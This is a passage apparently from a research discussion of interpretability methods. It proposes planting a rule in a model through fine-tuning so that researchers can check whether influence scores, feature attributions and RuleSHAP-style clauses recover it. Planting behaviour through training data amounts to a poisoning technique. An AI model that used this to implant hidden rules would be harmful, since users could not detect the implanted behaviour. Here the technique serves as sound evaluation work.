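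The combination would also need a test in which training examples cause the behaviour. RuleSHAP's triggers can't provide one, because they came from instructions and left the model's parameters unchanged. Planting a rule through fine-tuning, as with the planted error proposed for the heart-disease SVM, would let researchers check each part of the method separately: whether the influence scores identify the planted examples, whether the attributions rank the right features first, and whether the finished clause matches the planted rule.
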